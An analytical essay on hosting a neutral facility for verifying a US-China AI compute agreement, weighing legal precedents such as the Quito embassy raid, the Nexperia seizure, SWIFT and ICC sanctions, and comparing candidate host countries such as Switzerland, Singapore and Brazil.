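In December 2023, Jorge Glas, a former vice-president of Ecuador with convictions for bribery and illicit association, took refuge in Mexico's embassy in Quito. In February 2024, Ecuador asked for permission to enter the embassy and arrest him, and Mexico refused. On 5 April, Mexico granted him political asylum. Ecuador called the asylum unlawful but said it would continue to protect the embassy, as the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations requires. At about ten that night, armed Ecuadorian officers entered without permission, restrained the deputy chief of mission and took Glas away. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Order of 23 May 2024* (2024) sets out these events.

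Ecuador said its president had authorised the raid because Glas might flee, but the Convention has no exception for flight risk. A host that objects to what an embassy is doing can expel the diplomats or break off relations, but it may not enter the embassy.

Mexico broke off relations the next day and sued on 11 April. It also asked the Court for interim orders to protect its premises and archives. The Court declined on 23 May because Ecuador had promised in court to protect them, and the judges treated that promise as binding. Judge Aurescu agreed with the result but pointed out that Ecuador had broken an earlier promise on the day it was made. He thought the Court could have required Ecuador to report regularly on whether it was keeping the new one.

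The main case has moved slowly. The International Court of Justice's scheduling order, *Embassy of Mexico in Quito (Mexico v. Ecuador)* (2024), gave Mexico until April 2025 and Ecuador until January 2026 to file written arguments. El Imparcial's *Batalla legal de México vs Ecuador ante la Corte Internacional* (2026) still described the case as open on 3 November 2026, thirty-one months after the raid. The Court's judgments are binding, but it cannot enforce them, according to a Reuters report quoted in Mexico News Daily's *Mexico and Ecuador face off at the International Court of Justice*. A state that wins can ask the Security Council to act, but the United States and China each have a veto there.

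Ecuador took Glas into custody in one evening. He was still in prison in November 2026, according to El Imparcial's *Jueza que avaló la entrada de policías a la embajada de México* (2026). But Ecuador lost diplomatic relations with Mexico. Expreso's *Claudia Sheinbaum dice que México aún no retomará relaciones diplomáticas con Ecuador* (2026) reported in July that Mexico's president was still not ready to restore them.

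Most hosts hold back in such cases. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, lived in Ecuador's embassy in London from June 2012 to April 2019. Britain warned in 2012 that it could legally withdraw the building's diplomatic status, but it never did. British police entered to arrest him only when Ecuador invited them.

A raid on a neutral facility would not necessarily expose A's model. If A's files are encrypted, A can destroy the key in less than a second, and the weights in a chip's memory disappear soon after the power goes off. The raid would still end the check, and a court ruling years later would not replace the check's result.

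### Visas for the United Nations

A host can also stop people from reaching a building without entering it. In 1947 the United States agreed not to impede delegates and people invited by the UN from travelling to its headquarters in New York, whatever American relations with their governments, and to grant any visas they need as promptly as possible. When Congress approved the agreement, it added a reservation that nothing in the text weakened the country's right to safeguard its own security. American governments have relied on this reservation to refuse visas, but the UN's lawyers have maintained that it does not permit such refusals.

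In November 1988, the US State Department refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the chairman of the Palestine Liberation Organization, who wanted to address the UN General Assembly. It said he condoned and supported terrorism. The Assembly deplored the decision by 151 votes to 2 and, when the United States did not reverse it, moved the debate to Geneva, where Arafat spoke on 13 December.

The State Department did much the same on 29 August 2025, when it announced it was denying and revoking visas for Palestinian officials before that year's UN General Assembly. The Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, was among them, though staff of the Palestinian mission in New York could stay. The Assembly voted 145 to 5 to let Abbas speak by video, and he spoke on 25 September.

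The UN got round both refusals because a speech can be given anywhere, but a data centre could not be moved to Geneva in two weeks, and B's inspectors could not examine a chip as confidently by video as in person. Suppose B keeps thirty inspectors and guards at the facility and replaces them every six months. If the host stopped issuing visas, B would have nobody on site within six months, even if police never entered the building. Since nothing enters or leaves without both sides' agreement, checks would stop when the last of B's staff went home, or sooner if B no longer trusted the site.

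Austria promised the test ban organisation that it would admit experts regardless of its relations with their countries. The United States made a similar promise in 1947. The wording of such a promise may therefore matter less than whether the host has kept a security exception and who decides what that exception covers.

A host state's own courts sometimes make it keep its agreements. In December 1987, Congress passed a law to close the PLO's observer mission to the UN. The International Court of Justice advised unanimously in April 1988 that the United States had to submit the dispute to arbitration. It did not, but in June a federal judge in New York ruled that the law did not apply to the mission, because Congress had not clearly said it meant to override the 1947 headquarters agreement with the UN. The government did not appeal, and the mission stayed open.

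### A Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands

Unlike the UN and Mexico, which had treaties to invoke, the chipmaker Nexperia had no immunity. Nexperia is based in Nijmegen and makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech owns it through a subsidiary, Yuching Holding.

On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economics minister used the Goods Availability Act of 1952 to take powers to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. No minister had invoked the act since 1952, according to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). The government said Nexperia's chief executive had improperly moved money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity, and it feared that Europe would lose access to the company's products in an emergency. The minister's order could last at most a year, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff.

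Separately, members of Nexperia's board went to the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes. In October 2025, the Chamber suspended the chief executive, appointed a temporary director and placed all but one of the shares with an administrator. Yuching still owns the shares but no longer controls the vote at shareholders' meetings. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, a summary of its ruling of 11 February 2026, states that this arrangement is not expropriation.

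The United States was also involved. Wingtech was on an American export blacklist, and the day before the minister's order, the United States announced a rule extending the restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed firm. According to court papers published in October, American officials told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive to get an exemption. The minister denied acting under American pressure, but the Dutch government acknowledges that it was trying to secure an exemption for Nexperia.

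China retaliated by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants and subcontractors, which assemble and test many of its chips. The law firm CMS says the resulting shortage disrupted car production around the world. On 19 November, after talks with Beijing, the Dutch minister suspended the order, which had been in force for fifty days.

That did not return control of Nexperia to Wingtech, because the court's measures stayed in place. On 11 November 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two claims it had brought in a court in Dongguan, China. In one, Wingtech demanded all of Nexperia's shares free of charge if the Dutch investigation went ahead. Wingtech says it faces fines of up to €300 million (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026)). The Dongguan court had already frozen Nexperia assets worth 2.14 billion yuan. Wingtech will appeal, and says the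 Dutch ruling has no legal effect in China (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026)).

If A and B hired a private company to own and run the neutral facility, a minister could use an old emergency law to control the company's decisions and a judge could replace its director, as happened to Nexperia. If the company also had offices in China or the United States, courts there could issue orders that contradicted the host's. An international body with the immunities that Austria gives the test ban organisation would be much safer, because the minister's order and the judge's measures would breach the host's treaty. Even then, the minister might be able to act if that treaty had a broad security exception like the one in the Lockerbie treaty.

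In the Nexperia case, China got the Dutch minister to back down in seven weeks, but could not get the government to undo what independent judges had done. If a host stopped a check under pressure from A, B might persuade the government to reverse its decision, but a court order could still block the check. The Dutch passed a statute for the Lockerbie trial to keep their judges out of such disputes, and a country hosting AI verification computers could do the same.

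### Payment data and the banks of Iran

SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels, carries payment instructions between banks in most countries. In the early 2000s, it kept a full copy of its recent traffic at each of two data centres, in the Netherlands and Virginia. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury used emergency economic powers to subpoena data held in Virginia. SWIFT complied, and the public learned of this only in June 2006, from American newspapers.

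SWIFT's seat in Belgium did not protect it from American subpoenas, because its machines were in the United States. SWIFT then added a data centre in Switzerland, and from the start of 2010 it kept messages between European banks in Europe. American subpoenas could no longer reach a copy in the United States, so the US government needed European consent to get the data. Within months, the European Union signed an agreement to supply such data, on conditions that included a check of each request by Europol, the EU's police agency.

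A neutral facility should therefore keep no backups, logs or spare keys in A's or B's territory, unless the files belong to that country. It should also avoid an operator that a court in either country could order to hand over what it holds abroad.

Washington influenced whom SWIFT served even though SWIFT stored data in Europe. In March 2012, SWIFT disconnected about thirty Iranian banks to comply with European law, though the US Congress had also been considering sanctions against SWIFT. It reconnected most of the banks in 2016, after the nuclear deal with Iran.

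In 2018, the United States left the Iran nuclear deal and restored its sanctions. The EU stayed in and updated its blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with those sanctions. The US Treasury Secretary warned that SWIFT could face sanctions if it kept serving sanctioned Iranian banks. On 5 November, SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks, saying it did so to protect the stability of the financial system.

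SWIFT cut off Iranian banks in 2018 even though its host governments opposed the move and had a law against it, which is a serious warning for a neutral facility. SWIFT's member banks depend on access to dollars and had more to fear from the US Treasury than from the EU. A contractor supplying a neutral facility might make the same calculation.

### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and similar offences, sits in The Hague under a headquarters agreement with the Netherlands that makes its premises inviolable. On 6 February 2025, President Trump ordered sanctions over its investigations of Americans and Israelis, under the same emergency powers used for the SWIFT subpoenas. By the end of the year, the US government had sanctioned eight judges and three prosecutors. The order freezes their assets in the United States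 and forbids Americans to provide them with funds, goods or services.

The first official listed was the prosecutor, Karim Khan. He has since been removed from that post, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Two Weeks in Review* (2026) noted in August 2026. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that he had lost access to his Microsoft email account and that his bank accounts in Britain were blocked. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court as a whole. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge on the list, told *Le Monde* that American companies had closed his accounts and that a travel site had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. European banks also avoid customers on American sanctions lists, even when no European law requires them to.

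To prepare for worse disruption, the court paid staff three months' salary in advance in case its bank stopped serving it, and confirmed in October 2025 that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source product.

The US sanctions on individuals connected to the International Criminal Court did not involve entering its building, and the Netherlands, its host, broke no promise. The court kept working and convicted a Sudanese militia leader in October 2025. If Washington had sanctioned the whole court, American suppliers would have needed permission for any dealings with it, and many banks in other countries would probably have stopped serving it.

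A facility with about a hundred staff would be easier to disrupt than a court with roughly nine hundred. The United States would have no reason to sanction a facility while it valued the agreement, but it might do so after withdrawing, or threaten to when an assessor was about to report that an American company had broken the limit. A 2021 law lets China take similar measures against foreigners, though China has less control over international payments. A host might also have to apply sanctions of its own, as Switzerland did against Russia in 2022.

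### Chips, spare parts and updates

American export controls apply to most advanced AI chips, even those made in Taiwan, because the design software and manufacturing tools include American technology. A licence normally covers a particular user and place.

A host's access to chips may change quickly. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that let eighteen allies buy AI chips almost freely and capped sales to most other countries, including Switzerland, Austria and Singapore. The Trump administration announced in May that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply. The cap would not have affected a facility with 1,000 chips, because orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips did not count towards it. A decision aimed at the facility itself is a greater danger for A and B than a general rule like this one.

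Cutting off the facility's spare parts would take a long time to close it. Meta reported in 2024 that a training run on 16,384 Nvidia chips had suffered 220 interruptions from faulty chips or their memory in 54 days, or about nine faults a year for every hundred chips. A restart fixes many such faults, but even if each one destroyed a chip, a facility with 1,000 chips and no spares would have about 750 left after three years. A check that used to take 29 days would then take 39. A stock of a hundred spare chips would cover roughly the first year.

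The need for updates is a more awkward weakness. Chipmakers sign the low-level software on their chips, so nobody else can repair a security flaw in it. Confidential computing also relies on the manufacturer to vouch that each chip is genuine and has not been altered. Nvidia's standard tools check this against reference values and lists of withdrawn certificates on the company's servers. An air-gapped facility would need copies of these, which would go out of date, and Washington could forbid Nvidia to send new ones. The machines would keep working, but B would have less and less reason to believe their reports.

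China also restricts American chips. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged ways to track or disable H20 chips remotely, which Nvidia denied existed. That autumn, the authorities told large Chinese companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips, and Reuters reported in November that new state-funded data centres had to use Chinese chips. These rules do not apply to a building in a third country, but a government that keeps American chips out of state-funded data centres may not trust results from those chips about whether a rival has cheated.

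The US and Chinese governments have made it difficult to solve this by installing chips from both countries, which would also help the facility reproduce each side's results exactly. In May 2025, the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could breach American export controls. It soon softened the wording, but China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped carry out the American measure might be breaking Chinese law. An operator in a neutral country could therefore have faced American penalties for using the chips and Chinese penalties for refusing to.

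China can restrict the supply of other components too. In October 2025, it announced that some foreign-made goods would need a Chinese licence if rare earths from China accounted for as little as 0.1% of their value. It suspended the rule in November as part of a truce with the United States. Hard drives and cooling fans contain rare-earth magnets, so such a rule could affect a data centre that had bought nothing directly from China.

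### What inviolability covers

Inviolability mostly protects against entry, search and seizure. Ecuador plainly breached it. A minister's order that took over the operator's decisions but left the building alone would fall under other clauses, such as those on immunity from legal process and requisition. Similarly, the United States refused the visas without threatening the UN's premises in New York.

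Inviolability does not clearly prevent a host from cutting off the facility's electricity. The host must protect inviolable premises, and deliberately cutting their power would be hard to reconcile with that duty, but the basic rule does not mention supplies. The agreements for Camp Zeist and the test ban organisation therefore have separate clauses on supplies.

The facility could also store enough diesel for A and B to finish a check already under way if the host cut off grid power. A site with 1,000 chips needs about 1.5 megawatts, so a 29-day check uses roughly a million kilowatt-hours. Generators burn about 0.27 litres of diesel per kilowatt-hour, so the check would take about 280,000 litres, or nine or ten full road tankers, not counting the fuel needed for cooling. Storing that much fuel would create a fire risk, and a fire is one of the few reasons for which a host may presume consent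 to enter.

A break in communications might stop a check sooner than a power cut would, even if the calculations need no connection. If the host cut the lines from A's and B's cameras and sensors, A would not know whether a cable had failed or soldiers had arrived. A would then have good reason to wipe the machines, if it had the right to do so. The host could then claim it had only been repairing a cable.

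| Way to stop the facility | Who could do it | Does inviolability cover it? | How soon checks would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering by force | Host | Yes | Minutes |
| Seizing machines or taking over the operator | Host's ministers or courts | Only where it means entering or taking protected property; other immunities must do the rest | Days |
| Refusing visas | Host | No | Months, as staff leave |
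| Cutting power | Host or its electricity company | Not clearly | Minutes, or weeks with enough fuel |
| Cutting communications | Host | Not by itself; some agreements protect them separately | Minutes, if A or B wipes the machines |
| Withholding chips, parts or updates | United States, China or suppliers | No | Months to years |
| Blocking payments | United States or banks | No | Weeks to months |

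Inviolability protects most clearly against forced entry, which is also the method a host would find hardest to hide or explain. The host's promises don't cover the last two methods in the table, because the governments and companies that would use them have made no such promises. A and B could sign the hosting treaty themselves and promise not to use these methods. Using them would then at least breach the treaty.

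### How much power the host would have

One argument for Harack and colleagues' view is that a host could take little of value. A thousand AI chips are worth tens of millions of dollars, which is not much to a rich state, and the files would be useless to the host if A erased the keys in time. The two rivals could also build another facility elsewhere, though that might take a year or more.

Closing the facility for a month would delay B's discovery of a violation by about a month. The monitoring equipment in A's own data centres would continue to produce commitments, and the facility could check the backlog when it reopened. If the facility were B's only source of information, even a one-day closure would matter. With a million chips of the speed assumed earlier, A could perform the 10²⁵ operations that the agreement allows in about seven hours.

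A year-long closure would be much more serious, since A could put a forbidden model to use before anyone confirmed that it existed. A host's threat would matter little in a quiet period but a great deal during a disputed check, when B might leave the agreement if it got no answer.

The note by Harack and colleagues considers what a host could extract for itself, but the cases here suggest that the host would matter mainly to other governments. In the Nexperia affair, both Washington and Beijing wanted something from the Dutch, who had little to gain from being caught between them. If A expected to fail a check, the easiest way to avoid the result might be to persuade the host to claim it had found a safety problem with the building. A could offer a trade deal or threaten a tariff, and B might never be able to prove that it had. A host could also secretly give one side access, and the history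 of the Swiss cipher-machine company Crypto AG makes that suspicion hard to dismiss.

Harack and colleagues are probably right that hosting a small facility would not make a country powerful. It could still make the country a target for pressure, and a government that expected this might not want to host one.

### Several hosts instead of one

Placing facilities in several countries, as suggested, would work well against a host that acts alone. If Austria closed its site, A and B could send the files to one in Singapore. Austria would know this, so it would have less to gain from threatening to close the site.

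The benefit of using several host countries depends on whether they would fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each host has a 10% chance of stopping work in a given year for reasons of its own. If three hosts act independently, the chance that all three stop is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. Now add a 5% chance that a great power puts pressure on every host at once and they all give in. The chance of losing every site rises to about 5.1%, compared with 14.5% for a single site facing both risks. Two extra facilities therefore cut the risk by nearly two-thirds, but adding more could not bring it below 5%, because the shared pressure would stop them all.

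Forced entry, visas, and cuts to power or communications are mostly risks of the first kind, since they depend on the host. Export controls and financial sanctions are risks of the second kind. Export controls would stop updates on the same day for three facilities that use the same American chips, and sanctions would cause the same banking trouble for three operators with dollar accounts.

One site should be enough for a valid check, with the others in reserve. If A and B required all three facilities to confirm a result, any one host could block it, and the extra sites would make the system easier to stop. Harack and colleagues discuss a related problem with licences that allow chips to run. If a licence requires five keys kept in five places, destroying any one of them blocks every future licence.

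More sites also mean more places where someone could steal A's model. If each site had a 2% chance of a theft in a year and A sent its files to all three, the chance of at least one theft would be nearly 6%. A could reduce this risk by sending the files to one site at a time. The idle sites would still need guards and regular inspections by both sides, because a site left unwatched for two years would be no use in an emergency. Three sites of 1,000 chips each would therefore cost close to three times as much as one. Dividing 1,000 chips among the three sites would be cheaper, but if only one site survived, a 29-day check would take about 87 days.

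The choice of countries would matter more than their number. Three small European states that belong to the same market and rely on the same banks might all yield to the same threat. Hosts with different trading partners and suppliers would be harder to pressure all at once, but A and B would have to trust each host with their secrets.

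## Which countries might the United States and China both accept?

No government appears to have offered to host AI verification computers or said where it would accept them. Any view on which hosts the United States and China would accept must therefore rest on how they have behaved in other matters. The host would obviously need to be neutral, but "neutral" can describe a legal status in war or a foreign policy in peacetime.

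### Neutrality in war and non-alignment in peace

In law, a neutral state is one that stays out of a war between other states. The fifth Hague Convention of 1907 contains the main rules on neutrality in land war, and the United States and China are both parties to it. Neutral territory is inviolable, so a belligerent that attacked a facility there would break the law whatever the terms of the hosting agreement. In return, the neutral state must not let either side move troops or convoys of supplies across its territory.

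The Convention also covers communications equipment, which is relevant because a neutral facility's cameras and sensors would send data to both governments. Article 3 forbids a belligerent to set up a radio station or similar apparatus on neutral territory to communicate with its forces, or to use a purely military one that it built there before the war and never opened to public messages. In 1904, Russia had used such a station at Chefoo, in neutral China, to communicate with its besieged garrison at Port Arthur.

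A link used to report to civilian inspectors should fall outside this ban, but a link to a military intelligence agency might not. It may be safer for A and B to lease lines from the host's telephone company than to install their own transmitters, because Article 8 does not require a neutral state to stop belligerents from using cables or radio equipment that belong to the neutral state or to private companies. Under Article 9, if the host restricted or cut one side's line, it would have to do the same to the other's.

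Switzerland has been committed to staying neutral in every war since 1815, and Austria since 1955. Austria's neutrality law bans foreign military bases, so the United States and China would probably have to use civilian guards there.

Non-alignment is a political choice to stay out of great-power blocs, and a government can reverse it. Finland and Sweden were non-aligned for decades, then joined NATO in 2023 and 2024. India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, which has about 120 members, and Brazil is an observer. Membership does not oblige a country to treat the United States and China alike.

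The United States and China are at peace, so the Hague rules do not currently stop any host from favouring one of them. If war came, a non-aligned state could become neutral by staying out, but some would find that difficult. Singapore lets American warships and aircraft use its bases, and the UAE hosts American forces at Al Dhafra. If American forces fought China from either country, that country could hardly claim to be neutral.

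### How rivals have chosen before

The United States and Iran gave Algeria and Britain different roles when they settled the hostage crisis. Algeria, a non-aligned state, carried messages between them. On 19 January 1981 it issued two declarations setting out what each government had promised, so the two did not have to negotiate face to face. Nearly $8 billion of Iranian assets went into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. The money left the account only after Algeria certified that the 52 American hostages had left Iran.

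The declarations placed the claims tribunal in The Hague, "or any other place agreed by Iran and the United States". Iran accepted the Netherlands as host even though it was a NATO member. Iran's equal share in appointing the judges probably made this easier, because the host supplied a building and had no vote. China might likewise accept a host more closely aligned with the United States than with China if China had equal control of the verification computers.

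The tribunal also survived a severe breakdown. In September 1984, two of its Iranian judges physically attacked a Swedish colleague. Hearings stopped for months, until Iran replaced the two men. The tribunal has now completed more than 3,900 cases.

Under the Korean armistice of July 1953, each side instead chose its own neutral countries. The American-led UN Command chose Sweden and Switzerland for the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission, and the North Korean and Chinese commanders chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. The armistice defined a neutral nation as one whose combat forces had not fought in Korea, so Poland and Czechoslovakia qualified even though they were Soviet allies.

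The commission was supposed to check that neither side brought in extra troops or new types of weapon. Its inspection teams were stationed at five ports of entry in the North and five in the South. Each side chose half the officers, and nobody could break a tie when they disagreed. The UN Command accused the North of bringing in aircraft that the teams never saw, and in June 1956 it made the teams leave the southern ports. A year later it stopped observing the ban on new weapons.

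A separate commission, which looked after prisoners who refused to go home, had the same four members plus India. India chaired it and supplied all its guards, and India's fifth vote allowed the commission to reach a decision when the two pairs disagreed. It finished its work in early 1954, though a one-off task is easier than permanent inspection.

### What A and B would look for

Alignment on technology matters most, because a host committed to one side's technology policy may have to choose between that policy and the hosting treaty. A host that depends heavily on one power's market or weapons is also easier for that power to pressure. A country's legal record shows whether it has kept its promises to foreign institutions. Resistance to espionage includes both keeping spies out and not spying for either party.

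At this scale, the candidates differ little on the other two criteria, access to chips and power supply. A facility with 1,000 chips needs about 1.5 megawatts, which any of them could supply. Switzerland's Alps supercomputer in Lugano already has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. American export controls could affect any host, though a country with close ties to China would probably face more questions.

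Electricity supply would matter for the much larger data centre that Harack and colleagues imagine as a pledge. At 1.5 kilowatts each, 300,000 chips would need 450 megawatts. That is about 7% of Switzerland's average electricity consumption, and more than the 300 megawatts of extra data-centre capacity that Singapore planned in 2024. The UAE and Brazil could supply such a data centre more easily.

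### American technology pacts

Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) describes the initiative's aim as building a coalition to compete with China. Seven countries signed the Pax Silica declaration at the launch in December 2025, and 25 parties had signed by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).

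The *Pax Silica Declaration* is non-binding (Ng, 2025, *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*), but parts of it bear directly on a neutral facility. Its signatories seek to build trusted data centres and to cooperate in protecting sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". A host could argue that Chinese inspectors' access was not undue because the United States had agreed to it by treaty. That argument would be weaker if the United States withdrew from the treaty and asked the host to lock the inspectors out.

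A smaller group went further on 15 November 2026, four days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, by signing the San Francisco Declaration. The US State Department lists ten signatories, including Singapore. The others are the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, the UAE and Britain, according to the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). News reports such as InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026) relayed a Financial Times account that named only nine governments, omitting Singapore.

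The ten signatories call themselves "aligned partners". They promise to enforce their national policies on sensitive technology and critical infrastructure more strongly, and propose five working groups, including one on security. They define critical infrastructure to include digital systems whose data could do serious harm if exposed, and a verification centre might well fit that definition.

China's Foreign Ministry responded that AI is a common asset of humanity and that countries should not form exclusive blocs. Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, repeats this position in *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026) but criticises no American partner by name. The article also cites an American research centre's finding that many middle powers join several rival arrangements instead of choosing sides. China has therefore objected to the pact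 without ruling out any signatory as a host.

China has accepted US partner countries as venues before. In 2025, its trade negotiators met their American counterparts in London, Stockholm and Madrid, as well as Geneva. These talks are a limited precedent, because negotiators can take their papers home each night, while a verification facility would hold China's model weights during a check.

### Switzerland's record

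American and Chinese diplomats have met in Geneva since 1955, when their governments began ambassadors' talks there even though Washington did not recognise the People's Republic. The two governments held their first official AI dialogue in the city in May 2024, and in May 2025 they agreed there to suspend most of their new tariffs. Geneva also hosted the first Global Dialogue on AI governance in July 2026 (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026).

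Switzerland will also host an international AI summit in Geneva in June 2027 (Swissinfo, *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*, 2026). This is good evidence that the Swiss government wants a role in AI diplomacy, but much weaker evidence that Washington or Beijing would leave secrets in Switzerland, because delegates at a summit choose what to disclose.

The main objection to Switzerland is that it joined the EU's sanctions against Russia. The Federal Council decided to adopt them four days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The law of neutrality does not forbid this, since it mainly restricts military help. Switzerland did apply that restriction when it refused to let Germany send Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine.

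Russia did not accept the distinction. It put Switzerland on a list of "unfriendly" countries in March 2022. That August, it rejected a Swiss offer to represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, saying Switzerland had lost its neutral status. Yet Russian negotiators came to Geneva in February 2026 for talks with Ukraine and the United States, so Russia evidently still found the city useful for meetings.

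China has more to fear from future Swiss sanctions against it than from Switzerland's sanctions on Russia. Switzerland did not adopt the EU's 2021 sanctions on Chinese officials over Xinjiang, and China's ambassador in Bern warned in 2022 that relations would suffer if it did. If a conflict over Taiwan led the EU to sanction China, the Swiss government would have to decide again whether to follow, possibly while the verification computers held Chinese files.

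The Neutrality Initiative, a proposed amendment to the Swiss constitution, would have removed some of that uncertainty. It would have barred Switzerland from imposing sanctions on states at war, except UN sanctions and measures to prevent others from evading sanctions, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative*. Because China can veto UN sanctions, the amendment would have protected it considerably in a war, but little against sanctions imposed in peacetime.

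Swiss voters rejected the initiative on 27 September 2026, with every canton and 70.1% of voters opposed (New Vision's *Swiss reject plan to toughen neutrality* (2026); Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026)). Foreign Minister Ignazio Cassis said the country would remain neutral and keep deciding on sanctions case by case. A month earlier, Switzerland and Germany had jointly backed the sanctions on Russia (Swissinfo's *Switzerland and Germany reaffirm solidarity* (2026)). The result means that if A and B wanted a neutral facility to be exempt from Swiss sanctions, they would need to write the exemption into their own treaty.

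Switzerland also depends on the American market. In August 2025, the United States put a 39% tariff on Swiss goods, and in November it agreed to cut the rate to 15%. The Swiss Federal Council's *Declaration by Switzerland* (June 2026) offers further concessions if Washington keeps to the agreed tariffs. One would deny equal treatment in central government purchasing to countries with no binding international commitments on procurement. China has not joined the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, so the measure could well affect Chinese suppliers. Switzerland has also ordered American fighter aircraft and air defence missiles.

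Crypto AG, a Swiss company near Zug, sold cipher machines to more than a hundred countries. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought it in 1970 and rigged many of its machines to read customers' messages. The Germans sold their share in the 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018. Journalists exposed the operation in February 2020.

The affair goes back to the Algiers negotiations. A former head of the US National Security Agency told the Washington Post that he could answer about 85% of President Carter's questions on Iran's thinking during the hostage crisis. According to the newspaper, this was because both the Iranians and the Algerians used Crypto machines. The United States was therefore reading the messages of both Iran and Algeria, the mediator that both sides had accepted.

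China was not a Crypto customer, but it could draw two lessons from the case. The first is that Swiss origin does not make equipment safe, which A and B could address by buying nothing from Swiss suppliers and inspecting everything together. The second is that a sincere promise from the Federal Council might not reflect what its intelligence service is doing, which is harder to guard against. A parliamentary inquiry found that the service had known since 1993 who owned Crypto and had withheld this from most of the government.

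### Singapore and the Emirates

Singapore has good relations with both powers and has hosted politically sensitive meetings, including the first between the leaders of China and Taiwan, in 2015, and the 2018 summit between Trump and North Korea's Kim Jong Un. It also has dependable courts and a law on the immunities of international organisations. China is Singapore's largest partner for trade in goods, and the two governments upgraded their official partnership in 2023.

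This might have made Singapore the easiest compromise, but an "aligned partner" of Washington is a difficult choice for Beijing. Singapore was one of the first seven countries to sign the Pax Silica Declaration, in December 2025, and it signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026. It also relies on American fighter aircraft. Singapore could argue that it signed to protect its own trade. No public Chinese statement appears to address the point.

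China has also put pressure on Singapore by holding its goods in transit. In November 2016, Hong Kong customs officers seized nine Singaporean armoured vehicles on their way home from exercises in Taiwan and held them for about two months. Spare parts or encrypted drives for a facility in Singapore should therefore travel by routes that neither the United States nor China controls.

Singapore also faces espionage. In July 2025, its government disclosed that a hacking group called UNC3886 was attacking the country's critical infrastructure. Private researchers had linked the group to China, but the minister who announced the attack did not name a country.

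The UAE has plenty of electricity and money, and it has helped Russia and Ukraine exchange thousands of prisoners. It belongs to BRICS, a group that includes China, Russia, India and Brazil, and has bought American and Chinese weapons. But it has moved much closer to the United States on AI. It sent the AI company G42 and the investment firm MGX with its delegation to the June 2026 Pax Silica summit, according to the UAE Embassy in Washington.

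At that summit, the UAE proposed a platform to verify the location, control and authorised use of American AI chips, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). Experience with such a platform would be useful at a neutral facility, but Beijing might see it as help with enforcing American export controls.

Institutions in the Emirates also train their own AI models, so weights stolen from the facility would be worth more to the country than to a host without an AI industry. Reuters reported in 2019 that former American intelligence officers had helped the Emirates hack the phones of dissidents and foreign officials. The drone strikes on data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 are another reason for caution.

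### Austria, India and Brazil

Austria's agreement with the test ban organisation is probably the best legal model among the five candidates, and Vienna has long experience of nuclear diplomacy. But Austria is less free than Switzerland to stay out of other countries' disputes, because as an EU member it must apply sanctions once the EU has adopted them. It could block new sanctions, since adopting them requires unanimity, but that would put it in conflict with its EU partners.

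Austria is also connected to Pax Silica through the EU. The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the whole Union in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). An American official expected the Commission to also sign the San Francisco Declaration soon after the first ten signatories, but it is unclear whether it did.

Vienna is a poor place to keep secrets, partly because Austrian law for decades punished spying mainly when it harmed Austria itself. After a former Austrian intelligence officer was arrested in March 2024, the justice minister proposed extending the offence to cover spying on international organisations. Switzerland has some of the same problem. In 2015, the security company Kaspersky reported spyware at venues of the Iran nuclear talks, and Austria and Switzerland both opened investigations.

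India once had an unusually strong claim to be an umpire, as its role in Korea shows. India and Brazil were both outside the first Pax Silica group, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, but India has now signed the San Francisco Declaration. Its border with China is also disputed, and soldiers from both countries died in a clash there in 2020. Xi and Prime Minister Modi agreed in 2025 that their countries were partners rather than rivals, but China would still be unlikely to send its model weights to India.

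That leaves Brazil as the more plausible large non-aligned host. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed the consortium's 21 members in June, and Brazil, Switzerland and Austria were not among them. Membership had risen to 25 by August, so that list alone does not rule out a later signature. Brazil did not sign in San Francisco.

Brazil also has direct experience of verification between rivals. Since the early 1990s, it has shared a nuclear inspection agency with Argentina, based in Rio de Janeiro, in which each country's inspectors check the other's sites. In 2013, Brazil's Supreme Court upheld the immunity of a UN agency against claims by former workers.

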